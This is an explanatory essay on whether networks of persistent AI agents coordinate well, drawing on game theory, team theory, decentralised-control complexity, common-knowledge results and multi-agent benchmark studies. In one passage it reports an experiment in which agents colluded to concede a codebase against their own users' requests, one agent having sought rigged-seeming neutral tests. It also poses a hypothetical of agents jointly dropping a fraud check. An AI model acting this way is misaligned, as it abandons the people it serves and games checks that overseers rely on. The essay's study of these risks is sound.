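# Should networks of persistent AI agents with memory and tool access be expected to coordinate well?

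## What is a network of persistent AI agents, and what would coordinating well mean?

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text to a person, an agent can edit files, query a database, send messages or start other agents. Software companies already offer coding agents that accept a task, work on it in an isolated copy of the code and return a change for a person to review. As people run more agents for longer, the agents increasingly interact by editing shared code, passing tasks to one another and trading on behalf of different owners. Whether to expect such networks to coordinate well depends partly on evidence and partly on the definitions of "network" and "well".

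### One agent, then three

Suppose a small company runs an online shop and keeps its code in one repository, a shared store of files with a record of every change. Three agents maintain the code for a week. The bug agent fixes reported bugs, the feature agent adds new features, and the library agent keeps the shop's outside software components up to date.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four parts: a reasoning policy, which is normally the language model; a set of possible actions, each a tool call with particular settings; an internal memory; and a decision function that turns the history of earlier actions and their results into the next action. For example, an agent that fixes bugs reads that the checkout page crashes. It searches the repository, opens a file, runs the tests, finds one failing, edits the file and runs the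 tests again. Each step adds an action and its result to the history. When the history outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the software shortens it, and the agent loses any removed details it has not saved elsewhere.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model, the harness, the environment and the delegator as separate parts of one system. The harness is the software around the model: its instructions, memory store, tools, permissions and rules for retrying. The delegator, which much of the literature calls the *principal*, is the person or body the agent acts for. Coding agents perform better or worse when only the harness changes, so a result for a named model in a team is strictly a result for one configuration of that model.

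Persistence also has several parts, and Zhu and Cai distinguish six. Suppose the feature agent stops on Tuesday evening with a change half done. If it can resume on Wednesday, it has task persistence. Its running conversation with the shop's owner (interaction persistence), its notes on what broke last time (episodic memory) and a script it wrote for resetting the test database (skill persistence) may or may not still be available then. The repository keeps changing while the agent is idle (environmental persistence), and the agent's login to the live shop may still work long after the week's job is over (authority persistence). An agent can have any of these without the rest. Lasting permissions carry a different risk from lasting memory, because the rules and the people around the agent may have changed since somebody granted those permissions.

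A persistent agent is one whose memory, identity or files carry over from one task or session to the next. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) goes further and defines the agent by its identity, memory and executable code, which stay continuous while the model and the server can be replaced. On that view, the company could replace the feature agent's model on Wednesday and still have the same agent, with Tuesday's notes but possibly quite different behaviour. The view is harder to apply if somebody copies the memory into two processes, because it is then unclear whether the company has three agents or four.

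Persistence is also different from working on a long task. *Agents in the Large* (2026) uses "long-horizon" only for the length of work within a single task, and "long-lived setting" for the users, files, decisions and procedures whose effects outlast any one task. The shop's repository is a long-lived setting. An experiment that gives agents one big objective for twelve hours tests long-horizon work, but it gives little evidence about how a shortcut taken on Monday affects a new request on Friday.

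### How the agents connect

On Thursday the bug agent traces the crash to an outdated component and passes the task to the library agent with a note on what it has tried. This is a handoff, in which one agent gives another a task and whatever context it has written down. The library agent must rediscover anything missing from the note or do without it. Handoffs are simplest when the receiver behaves like a tool, with a defined request and reply, and current agents handle that better than working together as long-lived peers, according to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

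The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent, another open standard, which Google announced in 2025, lets agents advertise what they offer, exchange tasks, and pause a task until more input arrives. Zhu and Cai point out that neither protocol shows whether the receiving agent understood the request, or whether a task marked "completed" left the code in the state the principal intended.

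A network's *topology* is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies, two of which include an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. Depending on the design, the orchestrator may also overrule a sub-agent, keep a memory between rounds and decide when the work is finished.

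| Topology | Who can message whom | The shop's code | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator; no messages between agents | Each agent works in its own copy, and a script joins the results without comparing them | 58% |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each sub-agent | A lead agent splits the week's work and checks the pieces | 285% |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other agent | The three agents discuss changes until they agree | 263% |
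| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each sub-agent, plus some links between sub-agents | A lead agent assigns work, but the bug and library agents can question each other directly | 515% |

The overhead column lists the extra turns Kim and colleagues measured relative to a single agent, using models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may need fewer extra turns. The table also leaves out the code itself, which is a channel between agents in every shared codebase. If the library agent renames a function, the feature agent's work breaks whether or not the two exchange messages.

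### Communication, coordination, cooperation

Coordination means fitting actions together, while communication means passing messages. Agents can sometimes coordinate with surprisingly little communication, and they can fail to coordinate despite plenty of it. Kim and colleagues describe coordination as the strategic direction of the agents' activities, which suggests that somebody directs them. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) gives an older and broader definition, "managing dependencies between activities", and concludes that if no activity depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate.

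Their scheme pairs each kind of dependency with ways of managing it, and most of it carries over to the shop:

- If two agents need the only test server, they share a resource. They can take turns in order of arrival, follow a priority list, work from fixed time budgets or bid for it.
- If a new payment feature needs the upgraded component, the upgrade is a prerequisite. Somebody has to put the two jobs in order and give notice when the upgrade is in.
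- If two changes must go live at the same moment, the agents need a schedule.
- If the owner asks for "a faster checkout", somebody has to break that goal into subtasks before anyone can start.

A rule that whoever opens a file first owns it for the day can settle many of these conflicts with almost no messages. Without effective coordination, the bug agent and the feature agent can exchange many messages and still submit two changes that cannot both be merged.

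Cooperation, in the narrow sense used here, means giving something up to benefit others. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more broadly, for any attempt by agents to improve their joint welfare. Two small games from that paper show why the narrow sense needs its own word. In the Stag Hunt, two players each get 1 if both join a common venture. A player who joins alone gets −1.2, and a player who stays out gets 0. Similarly, moving the shop to a new programming framework is worthwhile if the agents do it together, but an agent that moves alone wastes its effort. An announcement can be enough to get both to move, because an agent that expects the other to move does best by moving too.

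In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 1 if both contribute and 0 if both hold back. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Agents can face this dilemma when deciding whether to write tests that protect everybody's code, if each agent's score depends only on its own output. Holding back scores higher whatever the other agent does, and in a single round, talking alone doesn't change that. A network can be good at solving coordination problems like the Stag Hunt but poor at solving cooperation problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, or the reverse.

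### One principal or several

The kind of problem the shop faces depends on whom the agents serve. If all three work for the company and care only about the state of the shop, they form a team with a shared goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) requires such a team to have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents that each seek the same prize for themselves don't qualify, because each prefers a different outcome. A company could accidentally break this condition by telling one agent to close as many bug reports as possible and another to ship as many features as possible.

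Agents that share a goal have no motive to hold back, but each one's success still depends on what the others do. Hammond and colleagues call the resulting failures *miscoordination* and give a small demonstration with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They trained one copy on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This is weak evidence about how today's agents behave, especially those that can talk first, but it does show that agents can block a road when each follows a convention that is sensible on its own.

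Now suppose the bug agent belongs to a contractor who earns a fee per closed report, and the library agent to a firm that sells one of the components. The network is now mixed-interest, because its members gain from working together but also have some competing goals. Hammond and colleagues call failure in such a network *conflict*, which they define as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Dafoe and colleagues separate "vertical" problems, between an agent and its principal, from "horizontal" ones, between several principals whose interests all count. A network with several owners has both. The contractor's agent may serve the contractor badly, which is a vertical problem, or it may do exactly what the contractor wants and still serve the shop badly, which is a horizontal one.

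### Better than what?

"Well" needs a comparison, and researchers use at least four.

The most demanding comparison for a team with one owner is a single agent that does the whole job on the same budget, called the *solo baseline*. The *coordination gap* is the single agent's result minus the team's, so it is positive when dividing the work made the result worse. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes counting every message about twice toward the budget, because one agent spends tokens (the word fragments that models process) to write it and another spends tokens to read it.

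Splitting a fixed budget has a further cost, which *PACE* (2026) puts in a formula. Let $S$ be the tokens that all the agents together spend on instructions and message history. With $K$ agents, $T$ rounds of exchange and a total budget of $B$ tokens, the tokens left for reasoning in each call are

$$\frac{B - S}{K \times T},$$

or zero if the overhead uses up the whole budget.

Suppose three agents share a budget of 90,000 tokens over five rounds, and each agent uses 5,000 tokens on overhead. That leaves 75,000 tokens, or 5,000 for each of their 15 calls. A lone agent with the same budget would pay the overhead once and have 85,000 tokens for a single unbroken line of reasoning. The team has only 10,000 fewer tokens in total, but it has much less room for reasoning in each call, which matters a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

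Studies define "the same budget" differently. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and report matched averages of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) calls that looser than a hard ceiling on every episode, and notes that the lone agent took 7.2 turns while the centralised team took 27.7. Its own, tighter ceiling covers the tokens that all the agents generate, including hidden reasoning, but not the tokens they read. A network whose agents exchange many messages therefore appears to use fewer tokens than it would under the count in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) instead compares *requested* budgets, on the grounds that the token counts reported for the models it tested were unreliable. If the budget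 limits time instead of tokens, three agents working in parallel may beat a lone agent that would win on tokens.

A less demanding test compares the network with the same agents working apart, which isolates what contact between them adds. Anthropic ran something close to this when it asked 45 agents with a shared forum to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the connected agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But the connected agents could search anywhere, and roughly half the flaws they found were outside the core directories where the separate agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens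 per flaw. Much of the apparent benefit of contact may therefore have come from being free to choose where to search.

Researchers on human teams often ask whether a group does as well as its best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, borrow two terms from that research. A team shows *weak synergy* if it beats the average of its members, and *strong synergy* if it matches or beats the best one. They measure the shortfall as the best member's score minus the team's score, divided by the best member's score, so zero means the team did as well as its best member.

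Finally, coordination can be compared with the best achievable result. When agents share a goal, Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination as the distance from that optimum, but nobody knows the optimum outside simple games. Pappu and colleagues use a stand-in, the share of problems that at least one team member gets right alone. A team would reach this score if it always followed the right member, though agents could in principle exceed it by solving together what none of them can solve alone.

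The comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same week. In an example with invented numbers, the shop has 100 open issues, the three agents together close 62, and the bug agent runs on the strongest model.

| Comparison | Issues closed (invented) | The team's 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug agent alone, whole budget | 66 | 4 short |
| Same three agents, no contact | 54 | 8 ahead |
| Best member (the bug agent) alone, its own third of the budget | 57 | 5 ahead |
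| Issues that at least one member could close alone | 78 | 16 short |

Teamwork can accurately be described as a 15% gain or a 6% loss, depending on the comparison. The bug agent appears twice in the table, and only its budget differs. For an owner deciding whether to pay for a network, the most important comparison is with the solo baseline. That comparison matters less when the agents have to be separate because they hold different permissions or belong to different firms. No single agent could then do the whole job, so it is more useful to compare the network's result with what the agents achieve without contact and with the best achievable result.

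### Well for whom?

Each of these comparisons needs a goal to score against, and agents can coordinate smoothly towards a goal their users never chose. In another experiment, Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to one software system and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At the start, none knew the others existed. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament based on the speed of their finished programs. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded the codebase to the Rust agent, abandoning what their own users had asked for. In one run, the Rust agent had looked beforehand for tests that would appear neutral but favour Rust.

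The agents coordinated successfully in that they stopped fighting and left one working system in place. But two of the three users got nothing they had requested. They might have accepted a fair contest if anyone had asked them, and in many of the other truces the agents did stop and ask for a human to intervene. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual, who has their own goals, from that of a planner, who considers the welfare of the whole population. The tournament may look acceptable to a planner but plainly bad to the user who wanted Go. When people want agents to compete or to check one another, cooperation between the agents is itself a failure, which Hammond and colleagues call collusion.

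A network can also affect people who are not the principal of any agent in it, such as the shop's customers. Zhu and Cai distinguish such people from those who delegate to a system or operate it, and argue that affected people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. If the three agents agree to drop a slow fraud check that keeps failing its tests, the repository will look tidier and every agent will have met its target, but customers will learn of any resulting fraud from their bank statements.

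## What does theory say to expect?

Economists and computer scientists worked out most of the relevant theory for people, firms and networked machines, long before language-model agents existed. Some of it gives good reasons to expect software agents to coordinate better than people do. Other results prove that agents with different information can lose value even when they are capable and share a goal. The theory doesn't settle the question, because much depends on which assumptions a real network meets.

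### The case for good coordination

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He assumes future AI that can do basically anything a person can. Such a company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that has worked well together, as many times as its computers allow. At Google, copies of one chief executive could replace 30,000 middle managers, so that every decision followed from a single vision. Patel says this firm would have no internal principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue something other than the firm's interest. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", with the copies exchanging internal numerical representations instead of sentences and a central model absorbing what each copy had learned.

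Patel gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way, and parts of his picture fit today's agents badly. Copying a model copies its abilities and dispositions, but an agent's goal on a given day also comes from its instructions. The agents in Anthropic's rewriting experiment were copies of one model, and they still fought because their users had asked for different things. Today's agents also mostly exchange text. Patel suggests in a footnote that AI firms may want to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress its information into what matters.

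His point about copying context holds up better. An orchestrator can give a sub-agent its entire record of a project, word for word, which no departing employee can do for a successor. But the sub-agent must still use tokens to read the record, and the two agents' information diverges again as soon as they start working on different files.

Patel's economics comes from Coase, who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employee instead agrees once to follow directions within certain limits. Running a firm also has costs, which rise as it grows, partly because the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and materials. A firm therefore tends to expand until organising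 one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

An orchestrator with its sub-agents resembles a firm in Coase's theory, and agents that trade for different owners resemble a market. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to cut the costs of search, communication and contracting in markets. An agent can collect many quotes at once, keep several negotiations open for months because it costs little to run, and check afterwards that the seller delivered. Some of the best matching methods require every participant to rank a huge number of options. Few people have the patience for this, so agents could make these methods practical.

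Patel expects much larger firms because he thinks the costs of organizing work inside them will fall so far. Lower costs of using markets would instead make firms smaller. Coase noted in a footnote about the telephone that most inventions change both kinds of cost, and that firms shrink if market costs fall more than internal ones. The transaction-cost argument is therefore a reason to expect more coordination in total, but not necessarily within one large hierarchy.

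Agents are also likely to send more messages when each one takes little effort. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When an agent can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort, it makes sense for each candidate to apply everywhere, but employers then have to screen many more letters and may make worse choices. The shop would have a similar problem if every customer's agent could file a bug report with no effort. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

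### What repeated play adds

When agents have different owners, cheap bargaining may not be enough, because each may still gain by breaking its word. Persistence can help here. In the Prisoner's Dilemma over writing tests, contributing together pays each agent 1, and holding back while the other contributes pays 1.5. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ that the same two agents play another. Each contributes until the other first holds back, and from then on never contributes again. Contributing throughout is worth

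$$1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

An agent that holds back gets 1.5 immediately and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good when $1/(1-\delta) \geq 1.5$, so agents can sustain cooperation if $\delta$, the chance of meeting again, is at least $1/3$.

The general result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. In a two-player game like this one, it applies to any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile partner. Some equilibrium yields those payoffs if the players are patient enough and can see each other's past moves. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

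Many of those equilibria are poor. If neither agent ever writes a test, neither gains by starting, whatever the value of $\delta$. In another equilibrium, the library agent contributes every week and the feature agent every second week, and cooperation ends permanently if either departs from the pattern. This requires $\delta$ to be at least about 0.77. The library agent gets 1 and −0.5 in alternate weeks, an average of 0.25, and the feature agent averages 1.25, so together they lose a quarter of what full cooperation would bring. The library agent accepts this because refusing would leave it with nothing. The folk theorem gives no way to predict which of these arrangements a network will fall into.

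Cooperation also depends heavily on memory. If an agent starts every session blank, or if its partner can return under a new name, the two are in effect playing a one-round game each time they meet. Persistent memory makes lasting cooperation possible, but it can also sustain bad agreements, including collusion against the agents' owners. A known end date can undo cooperation. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has a reason to contribute in it. That removes the reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the first.

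### One goal, different information

Agents that share a goal can still fall short of what they could achieve together if each has different information. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed *team theory* to study such groups. The method is to fix what each member observes, find the best rule for each to follow, and then calculate how much better the team could do if its members shared more information. That improvement is the most that the messages needed to share the information could be worth.

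Suppose the bug agent and the library agent share the shop's only test server. Each morning, each agent has an urgent job with probability one half, independently of the other, and sees only its own list. All urgent jobs are equally valuable. If both agents submit at once, the server crashes and neither job runs. If the agents pooled their information, they could complete a job whenever at least one was urgent, which happens on 75% of mornings. If they can't exchange messages and each submits whenever it has an urgent job, they complete one only when exactly one job is urgent, which happens on 50% of mornings. Reserving the server for the bug agent also yields 50%, and no other rule without messages does better, even if it involves tossing coins.

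The team therefore loses a third of the achievable value even though no agent is selfish or makes a mistake. A one-word message from the library agent on its urgent mornings would recover all of it, as long as the bug agent then waits. The message is worth sending if it uses up less than 0.25 units of value a morning on average. Otherwise, the team does better to stay silent. In Patel's firm, sharing uses up almost no value, so the loss nearly disappears. His conclusion is compatible with team theory, but it depends on how much value it takes to get information from one agent to another and have the second agent use it properly.

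### Planning for two is harder than planning for one

The test-server example has one decision a day and can be solved by hand. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) combined team theory with models of agents that act repeatedly, and classified how hard it is to design an optimal team according to what the members can observe and the penalty for sending messages. The best-known result on this difficulty is in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002).

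In this model, the world has a finite number of possible states. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the current state, and picks an action. Together, the actions determine the probabilities of the next state and of a reward that the whole team shares. An agent's plan specifies an action for every sequence of observations it could have received. The planner has to decide whether any set of plans, one per agent, earns at least a given expected total reward by a deadline.

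- With one agent that sees the full state, a computer can solve this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem's description.
- With one agent that sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.
- With two or more agents that each see only part of the state, it is *NEXP-complete*. Roughly, it is as hard as any problem for which a computer could check a proposed answer in exponential time. No polynomial-time method can solve every case, and this doesn't rest on any unproved conjecture. If a further, widely believed conjecture holds, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

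The second agent makes such a difference because a lone agent can summarize its history as a probability for each possible current state and plan from those probabilities. With two agents, the first one's best action depends on what the second will do, which depends on observations the first never saw. If there are two possible observations at each step, an agent has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. The planner has to choose an action for each history, and has to make these choices for both agents jointly.

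In an earlier version of the paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman prove the result with a puzzle about filling a square grid with tiles, under rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. If the two choices break a rule, the team loses a point. The agents can avoid every loss only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid. Twenty binary digits can specify a grid about a million squares wide, so a short description can define a puzzle with about a trillion squares.

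Settling for a near-optimal plan doesn't avoid the difficulty, because Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, cite a later proof that approximating the optimum is just as hard in the worst case. Many real problems are nowhere near the worst case, though, and Goldman and Zilberstein identify several easier classes. In the easiest, each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world, and the team's reward is the sum of separate rewards, so the problem splits into independent single-agent problems. Software engineers aim for something similar when they divide a program into modules with few connections.

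Communication has a mixed effect in this theory. For every class of problem that Goldman and Zilberstein study, adding messages that may carry a penalty leaves the worst case as hard as before. But when agents can communicate directly, sharing their raw observations is enough for optimal control, so they don't need to invent a richer language. The time between exchanges also matters a great deal. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier method for agents that share everything every $K$ steps, in which the number of states the planner must consider grows doubly exponentially with $K$. On this reasoning, agents that share information hourly face a much easier planning problem than agents that share it only when the work is done.

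None of this implies that a team will do worse than a solo agent on ordinary work. Planning the maintenance of the shop's code optimally is far out of reach for a single agent too, and human teams still release software despite facing the same mathematical limits. The theorem does give reason to doubt any general recipe for coordination and to prefer work that splits into largely independent parts.

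### Messages that may not arrive

Some joint actions require agents to know what the others know. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) ranks levels of group knowledge from weakest to strongest. At the weakest level, *distributed knowledge*, the group could work out a fact by pooling what its members know. At the next levels, somebody knows the fact, then everybody knows it, then everybody knows that everybody knows it. The fact is *common knowledge* if this chain continues without end.

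A puzzle about two children with muddy foreheads shows why it matters what agents know about each other's knowledge. Each child sees the other's mud but not their own. Their father tells them both together that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. Both answer no. He asks again, and now both answer yes, because each reasons that the other would have said yes the first time if their own forehead were clean. If the father had told each child privately, neither would ever have worked it out. For the same reason, a post in a channel that all the agents read can let each agent know that the others have the information too, which identical private messages can't do.

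In the *coordinated attack problem*, two generals camp on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. The first general proposes attacking at dawn. Even if the message arrives, the first general doesn't know that it did, so the second sends a confirmation. Now the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each delivery adds one level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of deliveries produces it.

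*Common knowledge revisited* gives the proof in two steps. Under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. But when delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them. Generals who start with no plan therefore never attack, even if every message arrives.

The word "sure" does most of the work here. In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, which grew out of a talk in 2000, Halpern presents the puzzle to game theorists with that same condition and no payoffs. Adding payoffs changes the conclusion. Suppose the library agent must switch on a new component at the same moment as the feature agent switches on a new checkout page. If both act, each gets 1. An agent that acts alone loses 9, and an agent that stays out gets 0. An agent that gives probability $p$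 to the other acting expects

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 9 = 10p - 9.$$

This is positive once $p$ exceeds 0.9, so each agent should act when it is more than 90% sure of the other.

An imperfect channel can provide enough confidence to act. Suppose the library agent sends one message that names noon and then acts at noon regardless, while the feature agent acts only if it receives the message. If 95% of messages arrive, the library agent can be 95% sure that the feature agent will act, and a feature agent that has received the message can be certain that the library agent will. The library agent expects to gain $0.95 - 0.05 \times 9 = 0.5$ from each attempt, whereas it would gain nothing by waiting for certainty. If only 80% of messages arrive, one message isn't enough, but sending it twice raises the chance that at least one copy arrives to 96%. This assumes that losses are independent,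 and an outage at noon would probably block both copies.

If the library agent waits for a confirmation before acting, the chance that one agent acts alone falls only from 5% to 4.75%. The confirmation can also get lost, in which case the feature agent may act alone. Confirmations are more useful if the sender tries again when none arrives.

If the two agents belong to one owner, they should act more readily. The owner loses 9 when a site goes down, whichever agent acted alone, so staying out also risks a loss. Acting is still worth $10p - 9$, but staying out is now worth $-9p$, so acting is better once $p$ exceeds 9/19, or about 47%.

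The theorem therefore rules out certainty but still allows plenty of useful coordination. This calculation depends on the probability that the other agent will act, which can be much lower than the probability that it received the message. The agent may misread the request, forget it or wait for a confirmation of its own. Ordinary software already resends lost messages, so doubt about whether the other agent will act is probably a bigger obstacle for AI agents than the channel itself.

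There are also ways around the problem. Halpern and Moses show that weaker forms of common knowledge, such as the kind needed to act within a bounded time of one another, are attainable in many practical cases. If all the processors base their knowledge on one shared memory, whatever one knows, all know, and it is therefore common knowledge. A shared repository comes close, provided the agents read it. The shop could also combine the component and the checkout page into a single change, so that there is nothing to synchronise. A group can also have common knowledge of what its members all learned before joining, as licensed drivers do of what a red light means. Copies of one model with the same standing instructions may start with many conventions in common, though identical habits can also lead them to collide or repeat the same mistake.

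### What each argument assumes

| Argument | Goals | Channels | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm of copies | Every copy serves the firm | Almost free and almost lossless | A central model absorbs what each copy learns |
| Lower transaction costs | Owners differ, and each agent serves its own faithfully | Cheap search and bargaining, with enforceable contracts | Enough to track offers and check delivery |
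| Folk theorem | May conflict, but the agents care about later rounds | Each agent can see what the others did | Agents recognise old partners and recall their conduct |
| Team theory | Identical | Limited or costly | Each agent acts on what it has observed or been told |
| Decentralised control | Identical | No free, complete exchange of observations | Each agent recalls all its own observations |
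| Coordinated attack | Identical, and each agent demands certainty | Any message may go missing | Separate, with no shared record |

The three results that count against good coordination assume agents that reason perfectly from what they know, so the losses in team theory are a minimum for a given flow of information. Agents that forget or misread things will lose more. If agents with one owner and a complete shared log still coordinate badly, missing information can't be the reason, and the likelier causes are poor reasoning, conflicting instructions or a failure to read the log. Good results on work that divides into separate modules are weak evidence about Patel's firm, because every theory here predicts them. A harder test for the optimistic case is work with many dependencies, in which each agent learns things the others need before they act.

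## Do teams of agents outperform one agent given the same budget?

Whether a team beats a lone agent depends largely on whether the work splits into parts that agents can do separately. Much of the evidence comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the preprint that compared independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same tasks, with the same prompts and tools. Each model worked alone and in all four kinds of team, usually with three working agents. The study covers six benchmarks and 260 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one benchmark.

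| Benchmark | Work | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions that take an expert 15 to 30 minutes | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts spread over many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
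| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The +81% on Finance Agent is a rise in success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all benchmarks and teams is −0.3%, but that figure depends mostly on the choice of benchmarks, because the gains on Finance Agent nearly cancel the losses on PlanCraft.

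The software results are small or negative, and less certain than the other results. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so a typical score for one model in one arrangement could be off by about 20 percentage points. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a larger loss on CooperBench, where coding agents lost nearly half their capability when paired.

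The models tested are also getting old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in autumn 2025. The others were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 3.7 before the researchers could run it on the two software benchmarks.

### Why splitting a task can waste the budget

A lone agent in PlanCraft makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. In the centralised team, one sub-agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. But the lookup is instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third sub-agent did anything necessary.

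Splitting the task still used tokens, because the orchestrator had to write assignments and the sub-agents had to read them and send back reports for the orchestrator to read. Under a fixed budget, these messages left fewer tokens for keeping track of the plan. Three agents also could not finish sooner by working at once, because each step in the recipe depends on the one before.

Financial questions are easier to divide. A lone agent researching a merger searched the news, then the company's filings, then followed one lead after another without covering the subject broadly enough. In the centralised team, one sub-agent read regulatory news, another read filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None needed to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

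An orchestrator that recognised a sequential task could hand the whole job to one sub-agent with only a little overhead. *PACE*, which proposes a method for comparing agent systems fairly, makes a similar formal argument that the best possible team is never worse than the best system without communication, because a team can always choose not to communicate. The PlanCraft losses are therefore evidence against these particular teams and the way they divided the work, but they don't show that every team must lose.

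### How equal was the budget?

Kim and colleagues describe the compute budget as constant, but the iteration limits they report make that hard to accept without qualification. They list a maximum of 10 iterations for the lone agent. A centralised team had three sub-agents, each allowed three iterations per round for up to five rounds, or up to 45 iterations in total, excluding the orchestrator's own. They also say that the lone agent received extra rounds to compensate, but don't make clear how this fits with the limit of 10.

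Their efficiency figures raise the same doubt. Across all the benchmarks, the lone agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and the centralised team 46.3%, but the lone agent had about three times as much success per thousand tokens. This implies that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens. The researchers may have matched the tokens used for reasoning but not those used for messages.

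If the teams did use more tokens than the single agent, that casts more doubt on their gains than on their losses. *PACE* proposes crediting a team with a gain only over a baseline that used at least as many resources. Ruling out a gain requires a baseline that does at least as well as the team while using no more. The losses on PlanCraft would therefore stand, because the teams did worse even with extra tokens. The gains on Finance Agent are less certain, since a single agent allowed three times as many searches might have closed part of the gap. The gap was large, though, as even the independent team, which used far fewer extra tokens than the centralised one, gained 57%.

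### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a lone agent already succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this *capability saturation*. The threshold comes from an equation they fitted to the results, with 20 coefficients for things such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the size of the team. Leaving aside one small term for duplicated work, the effect of a larger team is proportional to

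$$0.040 - 0.236\,b,$$

where $b$ is the lone agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at $b = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that point the equation predicts a gain from more agents, and above it a loss.

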